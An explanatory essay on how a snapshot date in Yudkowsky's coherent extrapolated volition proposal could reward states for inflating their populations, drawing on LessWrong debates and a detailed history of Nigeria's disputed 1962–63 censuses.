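# Inflating a population before the date that fixes whose values an AI extrapolates

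## How a headcount could shape an AI's values

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that a very advanced artificial intelligence should act on what humans would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in 2004. It is still often cited in debates about whose values a powerful AI should serve.

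The proposal starts from the values of real people, so someone has to decide which people count, and as of what date. If everyone alive on that date counts equally, a state or movement that knows the date in advance has an incentive to increase its numbers before then. The strength of that incentive depends on how the AI would combine people's wishes, whether the count credits individuals or states, and what a larger share would bring.

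### From one wish to everyone's

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later web page written largely by Yudkowsky, explains extrapolation with an example. Someone asks a friend to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds lemonade but no orange juice, and brings the lemonade, guessing that the thirsty person would have asked for it if they had known what was inside. The friend has taken a rough model of another person's mind, added a fact that person lacked, and acted on the result. A CEV system would do this on a vastly larger scale. The modeled person would learn new facts, weigh more arguments, and understand their own motives better.

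The friend has a harder job when two people are thirsty and there is room for only one kind of juice. Arbital advises bringing a juice both would like, if one exists. Otherwise, the friend should find a juice that one likes and the other can tolerate, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. A headcount doesn't help when everyone is content with the same juice, but it starts to look relevant when they aren't. Few hosts would toss a coin if nine people wanted apple, one wanted grape and nobody felt strongly.

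Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to the whole species. The AI would model each mind in as much detail as the task needed, work out how people would influence one another as they learned and matured, and look for wishes on which they would agree. Yudkowsky called this an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that might well replace itself with something people would like better. The first round therefore matters more, since the people in it also choose the rules for later rounds. For example, Yudkowsky says the first majority could decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

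### Who counts, and when

The extrapolation base is the set of people whose wishes the AI starts from. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* points out that designers cannot leave the choice of base to the AI, because to ask people whom to include, the AI would already need a list of people to ask.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed starting from humanity's billions "as they exist today". Arbital keeps that proposal and defends it as a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out to all of them. Living humans form a simple group that includes everyone involved in current politics. The group excludes the dead. Arbital says that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us", and that a supermajority of extrapolated people could still include him if they would want to. The group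 also excludes other mammals, which do not sponsor the project or get angry at people who seem to be taking over the world. Humans who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them.

The people whose values the AI would extrapolate include very young children, uncontacted tribes and any cryonically frozen patients whom future medicine could revive. None of them can currently support or oppose anything, but Arbital argues that ignoring powerless living people would be much worse behavior than ignoring the dead, that these people will live in the resulting future, and that their relatives might take offense. Including them also keeps the boundary simple. Infants matter most for a headcount because a baby born the day before it has the same standing as any adult, so a government that wanted more weight would not have to wait for anyone to grow up.

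Neither text gives a date. Yudkowsky put the number of people "today" at six billion, and more than eight billion are alive now. Any working version of CEV would need a snapshot date that fixes who belongs to the base. That date could be far off. Arbital describes CEV as too difficult a goal for the first advanced AI, and presents it as something that people can agree on now for others to carry out later, with commitments in between to hold them to it. Anyone who took such an agreement seriously could keep adding people until the snapshot date.

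Leaving the base open could let the AI itself inflate it. Moret wants to include every sentient being, present and future, and considers a rule under which the AI would satisfy whichever beings it expects to exist after it acts. Under that rule, the AI could mass-produce digital minds with easily satisfied wishes until those wishes outweighed everyone else's. Moret's remedy is to include new beings only once they exist, so that the beings already included control who comes next. A fixed snapshot date excludes all later arrivals, but it doesn't prevent inflation before that date, when humans decide how many people there will be.

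Giving every living person equal weight is only one option. A reader's comment beneath the Arbital page lists others, including weighting people by their current influence and giving equal weight to every human who has ever lived. The commenter also imagines a parent of many children who wants weight for the people who would have existed in future generations, but doubts that any of these options is an especially strong Schelling point.

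### When numbers would decide

CEV does not necessarily follow the majority. In the 2004 paper, a confused, minor preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. What Yudkowsky calls coherence rises when more people agree and falls when people actively disagree, and stronger feelings on either side have a larger effect. Blocking an outcome is meant to take less agreement than steering humanity toward a particular one. Where people's extrapolated wishes scatter unpredictably, the AI is supposed to leave the options open and wait for humanity to decide.

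A larger headcount makes little difference on many questions. If nearly everyone, on reflection, would want to avoid extinction, adding ten million people who agree changes nothing. If reflection leaves people divided over pizza toppings, the AI should not intervene. Headcount matters when large groups would still want incompatible things after learning and reflection, and the AI has to act on one of them.

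In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky imagines humanity splitting into two coherent blocs, one of 80% and one of 20%, and the larger bloc voting to disenfranchise the smaller or to make it grow up in the larger bloc's image. He called this "a real possibility" under the proposal as it then stood, but declined to write in protections because he thought doing so would amount to the programmers taking over the world.

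Arbital does suggest a check when it returns to the worry with a 90% majority of what it calls "selfish bastards". The AI would first extrapolate everyone, then extrapolate only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by contribution, and let that group approve or reject the first result as a whole. After a rejection, the AI would start again from all existing humans but discard the parts of their reasoning that, given unchecked power, would not care about anyone else. A second rejection would lead to a safe shutdown. The check would limit the advantage of a larger headcount, because a state that had doubled its population would get no extra weight in the contributors' vote. It would not remove that advantage, because the contributors could only approve or reject the result, and they might accept one skewed by the inflated population.

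### How much weight an extra person adds

Let N be the number of people in the base and n the number in some group. The group's weight share, its fraction of the total influence, is

s = n/N.

Now suppose the group adds k people who did not exist before, or at least were not in the count. Both the group and the total grow by k, so the new share is (n + k)/(N + k). Subtracting the old share gives the gain:

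(n + k)/(N + k) − n/N = k(N − n)/[N(N + k)] = k(1 − s)/(N + k).

In a world of 1,000 people, a group of 100 has a 10% share. If it adds 50 people, it has 150 out of 1,050, or about 14.3%, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Because of the factor (1 − s), the same 50 people would add less to the share of a larger group. A group with half the world's people would gain only 2.4 points. Other groups lose share in proportion to the share they had, so a rival with 300 people falls from 30% to 28.6% even if it loses no members.

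A large shift in a group's share takes many newcomers. To go from 10% to half of this small world, the group would need 800 newcomers, eight times its original size. If every group grows by the same percentage, their shares don't change.

The formula measures a group's weight, but the effect of that weight depends on how the AI combines people's views. A single percentage point could have almost no effect under one method and decide the entire future under another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a "parliamentary" method, in which each party can save its limited influence for the decisions it cares about most. In the original version, as Arbital describes it, a random participant becomes dictator if bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this fallback gives leverage to people who sincerely want others to suffer. If they are 1% of the population, and the harm they would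 do is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good, everyone else would give up nearly everything to avoid a 1% chance of their rule. Yudkowsky agreed in a 2023 note that this was reason enough to reject the fallback.

### Counting individuals or counting states

Under per-person weighting, as in CEV as Yudkowsky describes it, each person's own extrapolated wishes count equally, whichever state claims that person. Under state-block weighting, each state speaks for its people and is weighted by population. The CEV texts do not propose this, but governments negotiating over a shared AI might well prefer it because they would stay in charge of what their populations are taken to want.

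Suppose 40% of a country's people would, on reflection, reject their government's view of the good life. Under per-person weighting, their wishes count against that view. Under state-block weighting, the government speaks for them, so counting them gives more weight to a view they oppose.

The choice of weighting also determines which people are worth adding. Suppose the 100-person state in the small world gives citizenship to 50 people who already live elsewhere in that world. Per-person weighting gives the same result as before, because all 50 were already in the base and their wishes have not changed. Under state-block weighting, the state's share rises from 10% to 15%, a gain of k/N, because the total stays at 1,000. This is slightly more than it would gain from 50 births, because the other states lose the people it acquires.

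### Two different prizes

A headcount could determine people's shares of wealth as well as their influence over the AI's goals. If a powerful AI made the world enormously richer, people might agree to divide the new resources equally among everyone alive on a given date. The reader's comment on Arbital mentions equal redistribution among living humans as one thing a well-meaning world dictator might try. This is separate from CEV, which Yudkowsky imagined as emergency help for civilization plus perhaps a few background rules, without a promise of equal shares.

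The difference matters because influence loses its value as people's wishes converge, while resources do not. If everyone on Earth would hold exactly the same values after reflection, nobody would gain anything by having more votes. But if each person still received one equal portion of resources, a group with 150 members would collect 50 more portions than a group with 100, so the division would still reward growth.

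It is less clear who collects that reward. When the small world grows from 1,000 people to 1,050, everyone's portion shrinks by almost 5%, so the group's original members come out ahead only if they can draw on what the newcomers receive. A government can do this through taxes, and the head of a large family perhaps can too. An ordinary citizen whose neighbors have more children gets less. The incentive to grow therefore falls mainly on whoever controls a group's combined portion, and an AI would weaken it by giving each person their portion directly, where no government could take it.

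### Three ways to add people

No government is known to have enlarged its population to influence an AI, and no AI developer has announced a snapshot date. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, refers to a "basin of consensus" that could emerge from extrapolating humanity's moral traditions, but the passage doesn't involve counting people. States have long had other reasons to care about the size of their populations, such as seats in a legislature, and they have used three methods that could carry over to AI.

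Padding means recording people who do not exist, are absent, or have already been counted. Naturalization means granting citizenship to people who are already alive, so that they count for a new state. The third method is to raise the number of births, usually through policies known as pronatalism.

Padding a census with invented names would do little to sway an AI that modeled every individual mind, because those names have no minds behind them. It could work if the weights came from official population figures, as they probably would under state-block weighting. It might also work if the AI only estimated the wishes of humanity as a statistical aggregate, a possibility Yudkowsky allowed, because that estimate would need population totals from some source. An AI able to extrapolate the wishes of billions could presumably also notice that a province was reporting twice as many people as it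 fed, but only if its designers let it check.

Births produce real people, who would count under either weighting scheme. Their effect on the group's values is much less certain. Yudkowsky noted that the expectation of growing into an ordinary human adult lies in an infant's genes and parents, not in its mind at six months. If the AI extrapolated the infant strictly by itself, the infant might become something very unlike its family. The 2004 paper leaves it to the rest of humanity to say how such a mind ought to develop. If the AI assumed the upbringing the child was about to have, the parents' values would gain a likely supporter. If it assumed an upbringing among all of humankind, a state that had paid for a million births before the snapshot date might have added a million people with no particular attachment to its cause.

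## The argument over whether "everyone now alive" can be gamed

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, has argued twice that favoring people who are alive today would give those people bad incentives. Both arguments appeared in *evhub's Shortform*, his running page of brief notes on the forum LessWrong. One is about dividing wealth after advanced AI, and he calls it "random philosophical musings." The other is about CEV, and he says he doesn't think that argument matters much for present-day alignment work. The replies raise most of the obvious objections to worrying about inflated populations.

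### What Hubinger objected to

Hubinger's post on wealth discusses how humanity should divide its resources if advanced AI goes well. His first answer is to ask the AI, but he considers the question anyway because people's expectations about the future affect what they do now. People who expect the owners of AI systems to own the future have a reason to get control of those systems and to spend less on making them safe. People who expect every living human to get an equal share have a reason to spread their ideals and to "create as many people as possible that share your ideals".

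This post probably dates from 2023 or earlier. Hubinger referred to it in a later post about capitalism. A commenter there suggested dividing property rights in other galaxies equally among, for example, "humans existing in 2023".

Spreading ideals is faster than creating people and can work slightly better, because each convert also shrinks some other group. Under CEV, though, converts would help only if they kept their new beliefs after learning more and thinking longer, and a government could hardly know in advance which of them would. If wealth were being divided instead, converts could spend their shares on the cause immediately.

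Hubinger prefers some mix of two other rules. One puts resources wherever they do the most good, without special favor to existing people, and the other rewards people for the good they did beforehand. Neither rule rewards anyone for having more compatriots, but Joe Collman, a commenter, pointed out that the second could reward recklessness. Someone might have to choose between a plan with a 90% chance that everyone dies and a 10% chance that they save the world, and a plan with an 85% chance that everyone dies and a 15% chance that someone else saves it. A selfish person would pick the first, because they would be rewarded if it succeeded and nobody would be left to punish them if it failed.

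In the post on CEV, Hubinger starts from the principle in Yudkowsky's 2004 paper that the design should not give people a motive to fight over who runs it. He thinks the principle should go further, because the set of living humans is "hackable". His example is extending the lives of people whose values you like but not those of people whose values you dislike. Using medicine to keep 50 members of a group alive until the snapshot date would add as much to its headcount as 50 births. It may even work better, since a government knows far more about the values of its pensioners than about those of its infants.

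Hubinger also objects that chance decides who is alive on a given day. The rule leaves out someone who died a week before the date, someone born a week after it, and everyone who would have existed if history had gone slightly differently. He also worries about "tyrannies of the present", in which people alive now adopt policies that are radically unjust to later people. These objections are about fairness and would apply even if nobody tried to inflate a population.

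### Too little time, or an agreement not to race

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, told Hubinger that equal division among the living made perfect sense. Kosoy saw nothing irrational in present people favoring their own preferences. Kosoy also doubted that a race to add people would be a serious problem, because too little time remained before the "singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world. If there were more time, present people could agree on a strategy that avoided a wasteful race.

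The argument that there is too little time works well against births. Even a country that doubled its birth rate would need years to visibly change its share of more than eight billion people. But the deadline is the snapshot date, which could fall well after the first very capable AI if people left CEV for later, as Arbital advises. Some other methods are also quicker. Persuasion can spread in months, and under state-block weighting a government could naturalize people as fast as it could issue the papers.

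Two blocs of 500 people each would both benefit from agreeing not to inflate their populations. If one adds 50 people, its share rises to 52.4%. If both do, each still has half, and together they have raised 100 children without either gaining influence. But each bloc would do better still by secretly breaking the agreement while the other kept it. Births are also harder to police than missiles, because governments pay parents for many legitimate reasons, and an inspector can't easily tell whether a child benefit is meant to support families or to influence an AI.

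It would be easier to leave birth policy alone and fix each bloc's weight in advance, so that adding people would not increase it. But the blocs would have to agree on the weights. A country that was growing quickly anyway would ask for a late date or projected figures, and a shrinking one would ask for current figures. Kosoy's cooperative strategy might well be possible, but the parties would first have to agree on most of what they would otherwise be competing over.

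### A fixed moment

Martin Randall, replying to Hubinger's post on CEV, pointed out that war and murder can already change the set of living humans, and that evil people already have reasons to use them. Randall suggested that CEV could use the people alive at a specific UTC timestamp. The AI might need a fixed timestamp anyway, because a calculation that restarted with every birth and death might never finish.

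For most groups, killing outsiders adds less weight than gaining the same number of members. In the small world of 1,000 people, 50 outside deaths would raise the share held by the group of 100 by about 0.5 percentage points, while 50 new members would raise it by 4.3. Killing has a slight advantage for a very large bloc. A group with 500 of the 1,000 people would gain 2.6 points from 50 outside deaths and 2.4 from 50 births.

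A timestamp would stop anyone from gaining by either method after the chosen moment. Before then, the incentive would remain or even grow, since everyone would know the deadline for births. A date in the past avoids this problem because nobody can add people to it. The commenter who suggested dividing galaxies among the humans of 2023 chose such a date, but was discussing property and gave the year only as an example.

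If CEV uses a past date, some of the people alive on that date will have died before the AI does its calculation. If the AI includes them, it has to work out their wishes from whatever records they left. If it leaves them out, groups can once again gain by outliving their rivals, which is the kind of hacking Hubinger described.

Randall also answered the complaints about fairness by pointing out that people in the base can care about past and future people, and that CEV would take this into account. Randall thought this should be enough to prevent radical injustice, even if it wasn't perfectly fair. Kosoy gave a similar answer about wealth, after another commenter argued that people who didn't know whether they would live early or late in history wouldn't give everything to the early ones. Kosoy declined to reason from that position of ignorance, and added that if there were a valid argument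 for giving later people more, a superintelligent AI acting on Kosoy's behalf would understand it and act on it. Both answers depend on what present people would turn out to care about, so a group would still have the same reason to add people who care about what it cares about.

### Motives people already have

A commenter, Max H, told Hubinger that people already have plenty of ordinary reasons to seek power and spread their values, apart from CEV. That is true, but CEV could still add another. The added reason might change less than Hubinger fears, because a government that already wants more soldiers and taxpayers has probably tried the easier ways of getting them. The ordinary reasons would also make it hard to prove that a government was raising births to influence an AI.

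Max H argued against fixing the details of a procedure in advance, because a powerful faction that disliked the procedure would have more reason to take power first and change it. Max H would rather start with roughly all humans who are alive at a particular future moment and above a certain threshold of development, and let their extrapolated wishes expand or shrink the group.

The threshold would make births less useful. If it were set at age ten, a government would have to start its baby boom more than ten years before the date. Letting the set shrink is riskier. Yudkowsky had already imagined a bloc of 80% voting to disenfranchise the other 20%, and under a rule that allows this, a group that grew large enough could gain far more than the proportional weight of its extra members. Max H's warning about factions also applies to this version, since somebody powerful may dislike the rule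 "everyone above the threshold on that date".

Another commenter said that CEV had always been a bad goal and that no procedure could remove the motive to fight over it. The commenter expected people's values to diverge as constraints on them fell away, rather than converge as people became more intelligent, so it would always matter who was in charge.

The others disagreed about how much starting conditions matter. Max H doubted that they would much affect questions such as how heavily to weight distant ancestors. Martín Soto thought the outcome could depend on them drastically, even among effective altruists, a fairly like-minded group who try to do good through evidence and reasoning. He thought two slightly different methods of deliberation could lead to futures that were each worth less than a tenth as much by the other's standards. Steven Byrnes accepted some arbitrariness as unavoidable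 but thought people should feel happy about many possible outcomes.

If Max H's view holds for living populations too, extra people are mostly a waste of money. Adding them isn't clearly worthwhile on Soto's view either, because a government would have to know which way the starting conditions pushed the result, and it can't plan around small differences between methods of deliberation. A government would gain most from adding people whose values would diverge predictably, for example along religious lines that survived any amount of reflection. Even then, its incentive would depend on how much the rule rewards growth. A rule that offers half a point for 50 extra people gives a government less reason to add them than one that offers four points.

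### Hubinger's two stages

Hubinger's favorite solution is to run CEV twice. The AI would first extrapolate the values of the people then alive, but only to settle "what mathematical objects should or should not count as humans". It would then extrapolate the values of everyone in that class and act on the result. A mathematical object here is presumably a mind described as a pattern, whether or not anyone has ever had that mind, so the class could include the dead, the unborn and people who never lived.

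If the class included every possible person, nobody could inflate it by having children. A baby born the day before the snapshot date would already have belonged to it as a possible person, and so would any possible siblings who were never born. Someone who copied their own mind a trillion times could outnumber everyone else in an ordinary headcount, but the copies would add nothing to a list that already contained that mind once.

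The first stage, however, is still a headcount of the living. A state could no longer add people to gain weight in the final calculation, but it could add them to try to influence the definition of who takes part. Extra people would matter only where the living remained divided on reflection, perhaps over whether to include embryos, uploaded minds or heavily altered descendants.

A close division could be dangerous under some voting rules. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* uses the term "Condorcet AI" for a system that consults billions of extrapolated humans and chooses any option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. A 51% majority whose members agreed about everything would win all those votes, however much the other 49% stood to lose. If Hubinger's first stage worked this way, a bloc with 49% of eight billion people would need just over 160 million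 newcomers to write the definition of a human by itself, which would give it control over everything that followed.

The definition also doesn't settle how much each member of the class should count. If the class were infinite, equal weights would be impossible, since they would add up to either infinity or zero. If it were finite but included every possible human, nearly all the weight would go to people who had never existed. One commenter worried that humans from "very odd branches" of history would outweigh everyone here, and suggested favoring possible humans whose values are compatible with ours, but admitted that this felt weak and arbitrary. The result could also depend on the headcount again if the AI judged compatibility by surveying the people who actually live here.

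Hubinger accepts that ordinary CEV might arrive at the same two stages if people came to think this way. He would still lock them in, because that would remove many of the perverse incentives beforehand. Locking them in probably would remove the incentive to add people for the second stage. The incentive to add people for the first stage would be roughly proportional to how much people disagree about who is human.

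### Would powerful people accept equal weights?

The risk of gaming matters much less if nobody would build an AI that gave every living person equal weight. Commenters argued about that in 2025 under *Moral Alignment*, a LessWrong post about aligning AI with the interests of all sentient beings. Julian Bradshaw had objected that CEV takes only humans as sources of values. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that this confused morality with game theory. In his view, each person would ideally like the AI to follow their own values alone, and includes other people because they have to cooperate to build it, which they don't have to do with animals such as shrimp.

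One commenter was sympathetic to this reasoning but thought that if people get a place in the bargain because others need their cooperation, AI company employees and heads of state should get far more than an equal share. The commenter knew of no bargaining problem that had ended with everyone in the world weighted equally, and added that most democracies don't weight their own citizens equally either. The commenter thought it much more likely that a few powerful people, some of them representing nations, would negotiate an ad hoc division.

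Habryka thought the need to audit the AI's instructions would push the negotiators toward a simple principle. More complicated terms would be harder to agree on, making people more likely to race for control instead. Habryka would support equal weights mainly because any reasonable division was so much better than a fight. Equal weights also seemed to Habryka a fairly small step from existing practice, since direct democracies exist and "one person one vote" is already close to how people govern themselves.

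Others doubted the comparison with democracy. One argued that governments had shared power because they needed the public's labor and ideas, and that nothing guarantees they will always need them. In the 1990s, American politicians expected trade and prosperity to make China more democratic, but China grew richer without becoming more democratic, and its government used the new technology for surveillance. Another commenter noted that countries don't hold referendums on firing nuclear weapons. Habryka answered that a nuclear launch leaves no time for a vote, whereas choosing an AI's values should leave enough. The commenter replied that leaders rarely hold referendums on anything, and that a leader could tell unhappy citizens they should have voted for someone else.

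The skeptics' view seems more plausible as a prediction. Equal weights are simple to check, but so is a deal that gives three governments a third each, and only those three have to accept it. People without much power can, however, rally around equal weights. A supporter of Habryka's position made this case, warning that if vegans insisted on adding animals, Mormons on adding God and ancestor worshippers on adding their great-grandfathers, the coalition would collapse and the powerful would get their way. Weaker parties therefore have good reason to demand equal weights, though they may still not get them.

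If the powerful do strike their own bargain, adding people will probably gain a group much less influence. If the negotiators based a fifth of the total weight on population and the rest on money, armies and control of AI, the group of 100 that added 50 members would gain about 0.9 of a percentage point instead of 4.3.

Population could still matter in such a bargain, because negotiators for nations need arguments for a larger share, and having more people is an easy one to make. The small group of powerful men who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 agreed to divide seats in the House of Representatives by population. Their count included three-fifths of enslaved people, who could not vote, and this gave extra seats to the states that enslaved them. A bargain of that kind over an AI would be a form of state-block weighting.

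## Nigeria 1962–63: adding people on paper

When Nigeria became independent in 1960, its system of representation was much like the American one. Its regions held seats in the federal House of Representatives roughly in proportion to their populations, so a region could gain seats by reporting more people, and this could change who governed the country.

A census in 1952–53, in the last years of British rule, put more than half the population in the Northern Region. Obono and Omoluabi (2014), in *Technical and political aspects of the 2006 Nigerian population and housing Census*, explain that the 1954 constitution gave the North half the seats because of those figures, and the Eastern and Western Regions shared the rest. A different party dominated each region. Ahmadu Bello's Northern People's Congress was supported mainly by the Hausa and Fulani, while the NCNC, which Michael Okpara came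 to lead, had its base among the Igbo of the East. These two parties governed the federation together, and the main party of the Yoruba West was in opposition.

According to Serra and Jerven's *Contested Numbers* (2021), the next census, in 1962, would determine how many seats each region had and guide how the federal government shared out revenue and social services. It would also supply the electoral roll for the 1964 federal election, since every eligible person would receive a voter's card after the enumerator's visit.

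Neighborhoods had their own reasons to mislead the enumerators. An informant told Serra that, according to his father, people on Lagos Island vandalized public taps shortly before the 1963 count. They also reportedly carried tombstones back to a cemetery that had become a playground, so that the area would seem to have nowhere to play. This is one secondhand story, and nobody knows how common such tricks were.

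### Three sets of figures

Adepoju and Ebigbola (1979), in *Nigeria*, give these regional results, here in millions:

| | 1952–53 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 16.8 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| East | 7.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| West | 6.1 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| Mid-West | in West | in West | 2.5 |
| Lagos | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sum of regions | 30.4 | 45.6 | 55.7 |
| North's share | 55% | 49% | 54% |

Published totals for Nigeria's population in 1952–53 run as high as 31.6 million, probably because the country's borders changed. The official total for 1963 was 55.6 million.

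The 1962 figures put less than half the population in the North for the first time, which threatened its majority in parliament. Fewer than 600,000 more people would have been enough to bring the North back above half if the other regions' figures had stayed the same.

The federal census officer judged the 1962 returns false, mainly because the East's figure was too high and the West had sent in returns for only 5 of its 62 divisions. *How Many Nigerians?* (Aluko, 1965) notes that a speaker quoted the officer's report in the House of Representatives but the government never published it. Obono and Omoluabi instead say that the prime minister, Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, fired the head of the census team after the count showed a slight southern majority. Eastern newspapers accused the North of continuing to count after the results were known. Waziri Ibrahim, the federal minister responsible for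 the census, suggested that the northern population might be 22 million or 30 million, and an Eastern politician took this to mean that the North was looking for its missing people.

The government canceled the results in February 1963 and held a second census that November. The North's figure rose from 22.5 to 29.8 million, an increase of almost a third in 18 months. The new total was close to the 30 million that the minister had mentioned and that the census officer's final report had reportedly estimated. The North's share of the national population rose by about four percentage points. It would have risen by seven if only the North's figure had changed, but the West and the new Mid-West together reported 2.8 million more people than the old Western Region had in 1962.

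The national total looked just as odd, because it implied that Nigeria had grown by 5.8% a year since 1953, a rate that Country Studies' *Census History* calls virtually impossible. Part of the explanation is that the 1952–53 count missed people, some of whom thought it had to do with taxes. But even if it missed a tenth of the population, the implied growth was still about 4.7% a year. The demographer P. O. Olusanya thought it had missed about 18%, which would bring the rate down to 4.2%. Government planners later assumed annual growth of 2.5%.

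Adepoju and Ebigbola list three estimates by demographers of the true population around 1963, ranging from 44.8 to 47.9 million. If these are right, the official total included 8 to 11 million people who did not exist or whom enumerators had counted more than once.

### The safeguards of 1963

The government had tried hard to prevent this. It took the census away from the regional governments and gave it to a new Census Board, with United Nations experts and members from every region. The board spent about £2.5 million and employed almost 150,000 enumerators. Balewa, a northerner whose party stood to lose from another low count in the north, headed the board.

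Two weeks before the main count, enumerators numbered the houses and asked how many males and females usually lived in each. This gave the board a figure to compare with the later returns. The check would work only against households that had not yet decided to exaggerate, since a household could give the same false answer twice.

The board also divided the country into more than 300 districts and chose 30 small enumeration areas in each as a sample. In these areas, an inspector from another region worked alongside the local enumerator. The board could estimate the district's population from the sample and compare the estimate with the full return. If officials had padded the rest of the district, the return would exceed the estimate.

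The check could work only if the list of sample areas stayed secret until the main count was over. Okpara, by then the Eastern premier, alleged that people in the North knew it beforehand. Anyone with the list could have filled the sample areas with visitors for the inspectors to count, which would have made an inflated return for the whole district look normal.

The main count lasted four days, from 5 to 8 November, compared with two weeks in 1962, because the board wanted to give people less time to move and be counted twice. Even so, Adepoju and Ebigbola describe mass migration to people's areas of origin. They attribute it to publicity that had led people to connect the size of their home area with revenue and seats.

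Enumerators were supposed to count only people they could see, at home or in special places such as hospitals, prisons and universities, and to stain each person's thumb to prevent double counting. Okpara said that Eastern inspectors had watched northern enumerators count in markets, record travelers without staining their thumbs and write down people they had not seen. Where families practiced purdah, the seclusion of women, enumerators allegedly could not enter and had to accept the household head's count of the wives and other females inside. Okpara also complained that northern enumerators had added the Eastern inspectors to the northern population, although the board had decided that inspectors should count toward their home areas.

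### What the tests showed, according to Okpara

Okpara published these accusations on 28 February 1964, along with the results of the statistical tests for every region except Lagos. He was a party to the dispute, and the district results come from his statement.

Serra and Jerven calculate from it that only 57.5% of the country's districts passed every test. In the West 57.4% of districts failed at least one, compared with 46.7% in the Mid-West and 43.4% in the North. All three rates were above the national rate of 42.5%, so the East's must have been lower.

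By that measure the North did better than the West. Okpara instead based his case on how badly the northern districts failed. Of the northern districts that failed any test, 64.5% failed every test, against 37% in the West and 42.9% in the Mid-West. So about 28% of all northern districts failed every test, compared with 21% in the West and 20% in the Mid-West. Those figures make the North look worse, but they hardly show that it was the only region with a problem.

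Okpara also objected that, in the northern returns, the sampled districts looked too much alike for a random selection, and that some districts had recorded more than 900 people in a day when anything over 600 was assumed to be difficult. He complained too that the board had published the figures before checking the ratios of men to women and of one age group to another. People who invent names tend not to invent a realistic mixture of infants, adults and old people, so these ratios can show where someone has padded a return.

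### Bello's answers

Bello, the Northern premier, turned the accusations back on the East. He said the North had let the board use the earlier house counts to re-estimate the districts that failed the tests and reduce their populations, but the East had refused.

The totals give some support for this. Obono and Omoluabi report that the first result in 1963 was 60.5 million, with the North 8.5 million ahead of the South. Census officials thought this was too high and cut it to about 55.6 million, which reduced the North's lead to 4 million. On those numbers, the North must have fallen from about 34.5 million to 29.8 million, while the South lost only about 200,000. The North seems to have taken nearly all of the reduction, though it may also have had the most padding to remove.

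Bello argued that enumerators who couldn't see women in purdah would probably miss some of them, making the northern figure too low. That is possible, and it would have been likely in earlier counts, when people feared taxes. By 1963, though, people expected higher counts to bring seats and services, so household heads had more reason to exaggerate than to hide anyone.

His point about the inspectors was better, since Easterners working in the North had no motive to help it inflate its population. But the inspectors worked only in the sample areas, so they did nothing to stop padding elsewhere if the sample was no longer secret.

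Bello also argued that the North had grown much less since the 1931 census than the East or West. Serra and Jerven regard the 1931 figures as highly unreliable. Tax riots had disrupted the count in the East, probably making its later growth look faster than it was, and the North had been dealing with a plague of locusts.

The most damaging charge against the East concerned the canceled 1962 count, in which its population had supposedly grown by 71% since 1953. That is about 6% a year, even less believable than the national rate that followed. Undercounting in the colonial census, which defenders of the Eastern figure blamed, can't account for all of the growth. Country Studies compares the 1953 and 1963 results in the southeast and finds some rural areas growing by almost 13% a year while their neighbors grew by 0.5%, a gap too large to come from differences in birth rates.

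The East's total also stayed at 12.4 million from 1962 to 1963. With ordinary growth it should have risen by nearly half a million, so at least one of the two counts was wrong.

Okpara and Bello were probably both right to accuse each other's region of padding its count. Serra and Jerven report that most scholars think padding was systematic, although Olusanya argued in the 1980s that poverty and illiteracy would have made Nigeria's censuses unreliable even without political rivalry. The 1963 tests showed that something had gone wrong in many districts, but they could not settle how many people to subtract from each region, and there was no authority that all the regions trusted to decide.

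### The lawsuit and the next census

Okpara called the results "worse than useless", but he lost his allies. Dennis Osadebay, the premier of the Mid-West, also rejected the figures at first but then accepted them. Samuel Akintola, the premier of the West, was on good terms with Bello's party and happy with his region's count. The demographer I. Ekanem speculated that the North had given the West higher figures because of this alliance, though there is no proof.

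In May 1964 the Eastern government asked the Supreme Court to declare the census unconstitutional and void. No regional government had sued the federal government there before. The court dismissed the suit, and that year's election went ahead on the disputed figures, amid violence and intimidation. The census quarrel helped to weaken Nigeria's first republic, which ended in military coups, and a civil war followed in 1967. Many other things contributed, but by March 1964 members of the northern parliament were already proposing to confiscate Igbo property and deport its owners in response to what they called Igbo cheating.

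After the war, the military government tried again to hold a census. The result mattered more than before, because since 1969 the government had divided growing oil revenue partly by population. The 1973 count came to 79.8 million, of whom 51.4 million, or 64%, were in the North. By this count, the North had grown by 5.6% a year since 1963 and the South by only about 1%. The United Nations estimated the population at 59.6 million, about 20 million lower. A new military government canceled the results in 1975.

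Planners went back to the 1963 figures and assumed a growth rate of 2.5% a year, then 3.2% from 1976. The North had won the argument in 1964 and continued to benefit from its figure for almost three decades.

### 1991 and 2006

Serra and Jerven describe the next census, in 1991, as the first accepted one since 1963, although newspapers sometimes say that the government annulled it too, as ThisDay's *What is the Population of Nigeria?* (2025) does. Obono and Omoluabi give much of the credit to the people in charge. The eight members of the board that ran the census were chosen for professional merit, and seven of them supervised zones drawn up by workload instead of representing particular states. The form did not ask about religion or ethnicity.

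The 1991 count was 89 million. If planners had kept applying their growth rates to the official 1963 figure, they would have expected about 123 million. Working backward from 89 million at 2.5% a year gives about 45 million for 1963, close to the demographers' estimates at the time. This is fairly strong evidence that the official 1963 figure was about 10 million too high, as long as the 1991 count was reasonably accurate.

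By 2006 the census had a new board of political appointees, one from every state. It also had much better technology. A British company printed each form with its own barcode, and the scanners that read the forms could detect photocopies by color differences invisible to people. Enumerators took thumbprints. Senior staff worked outside their home states, and the European Union paid for independent monitors, among them Obono and Omoluabi.

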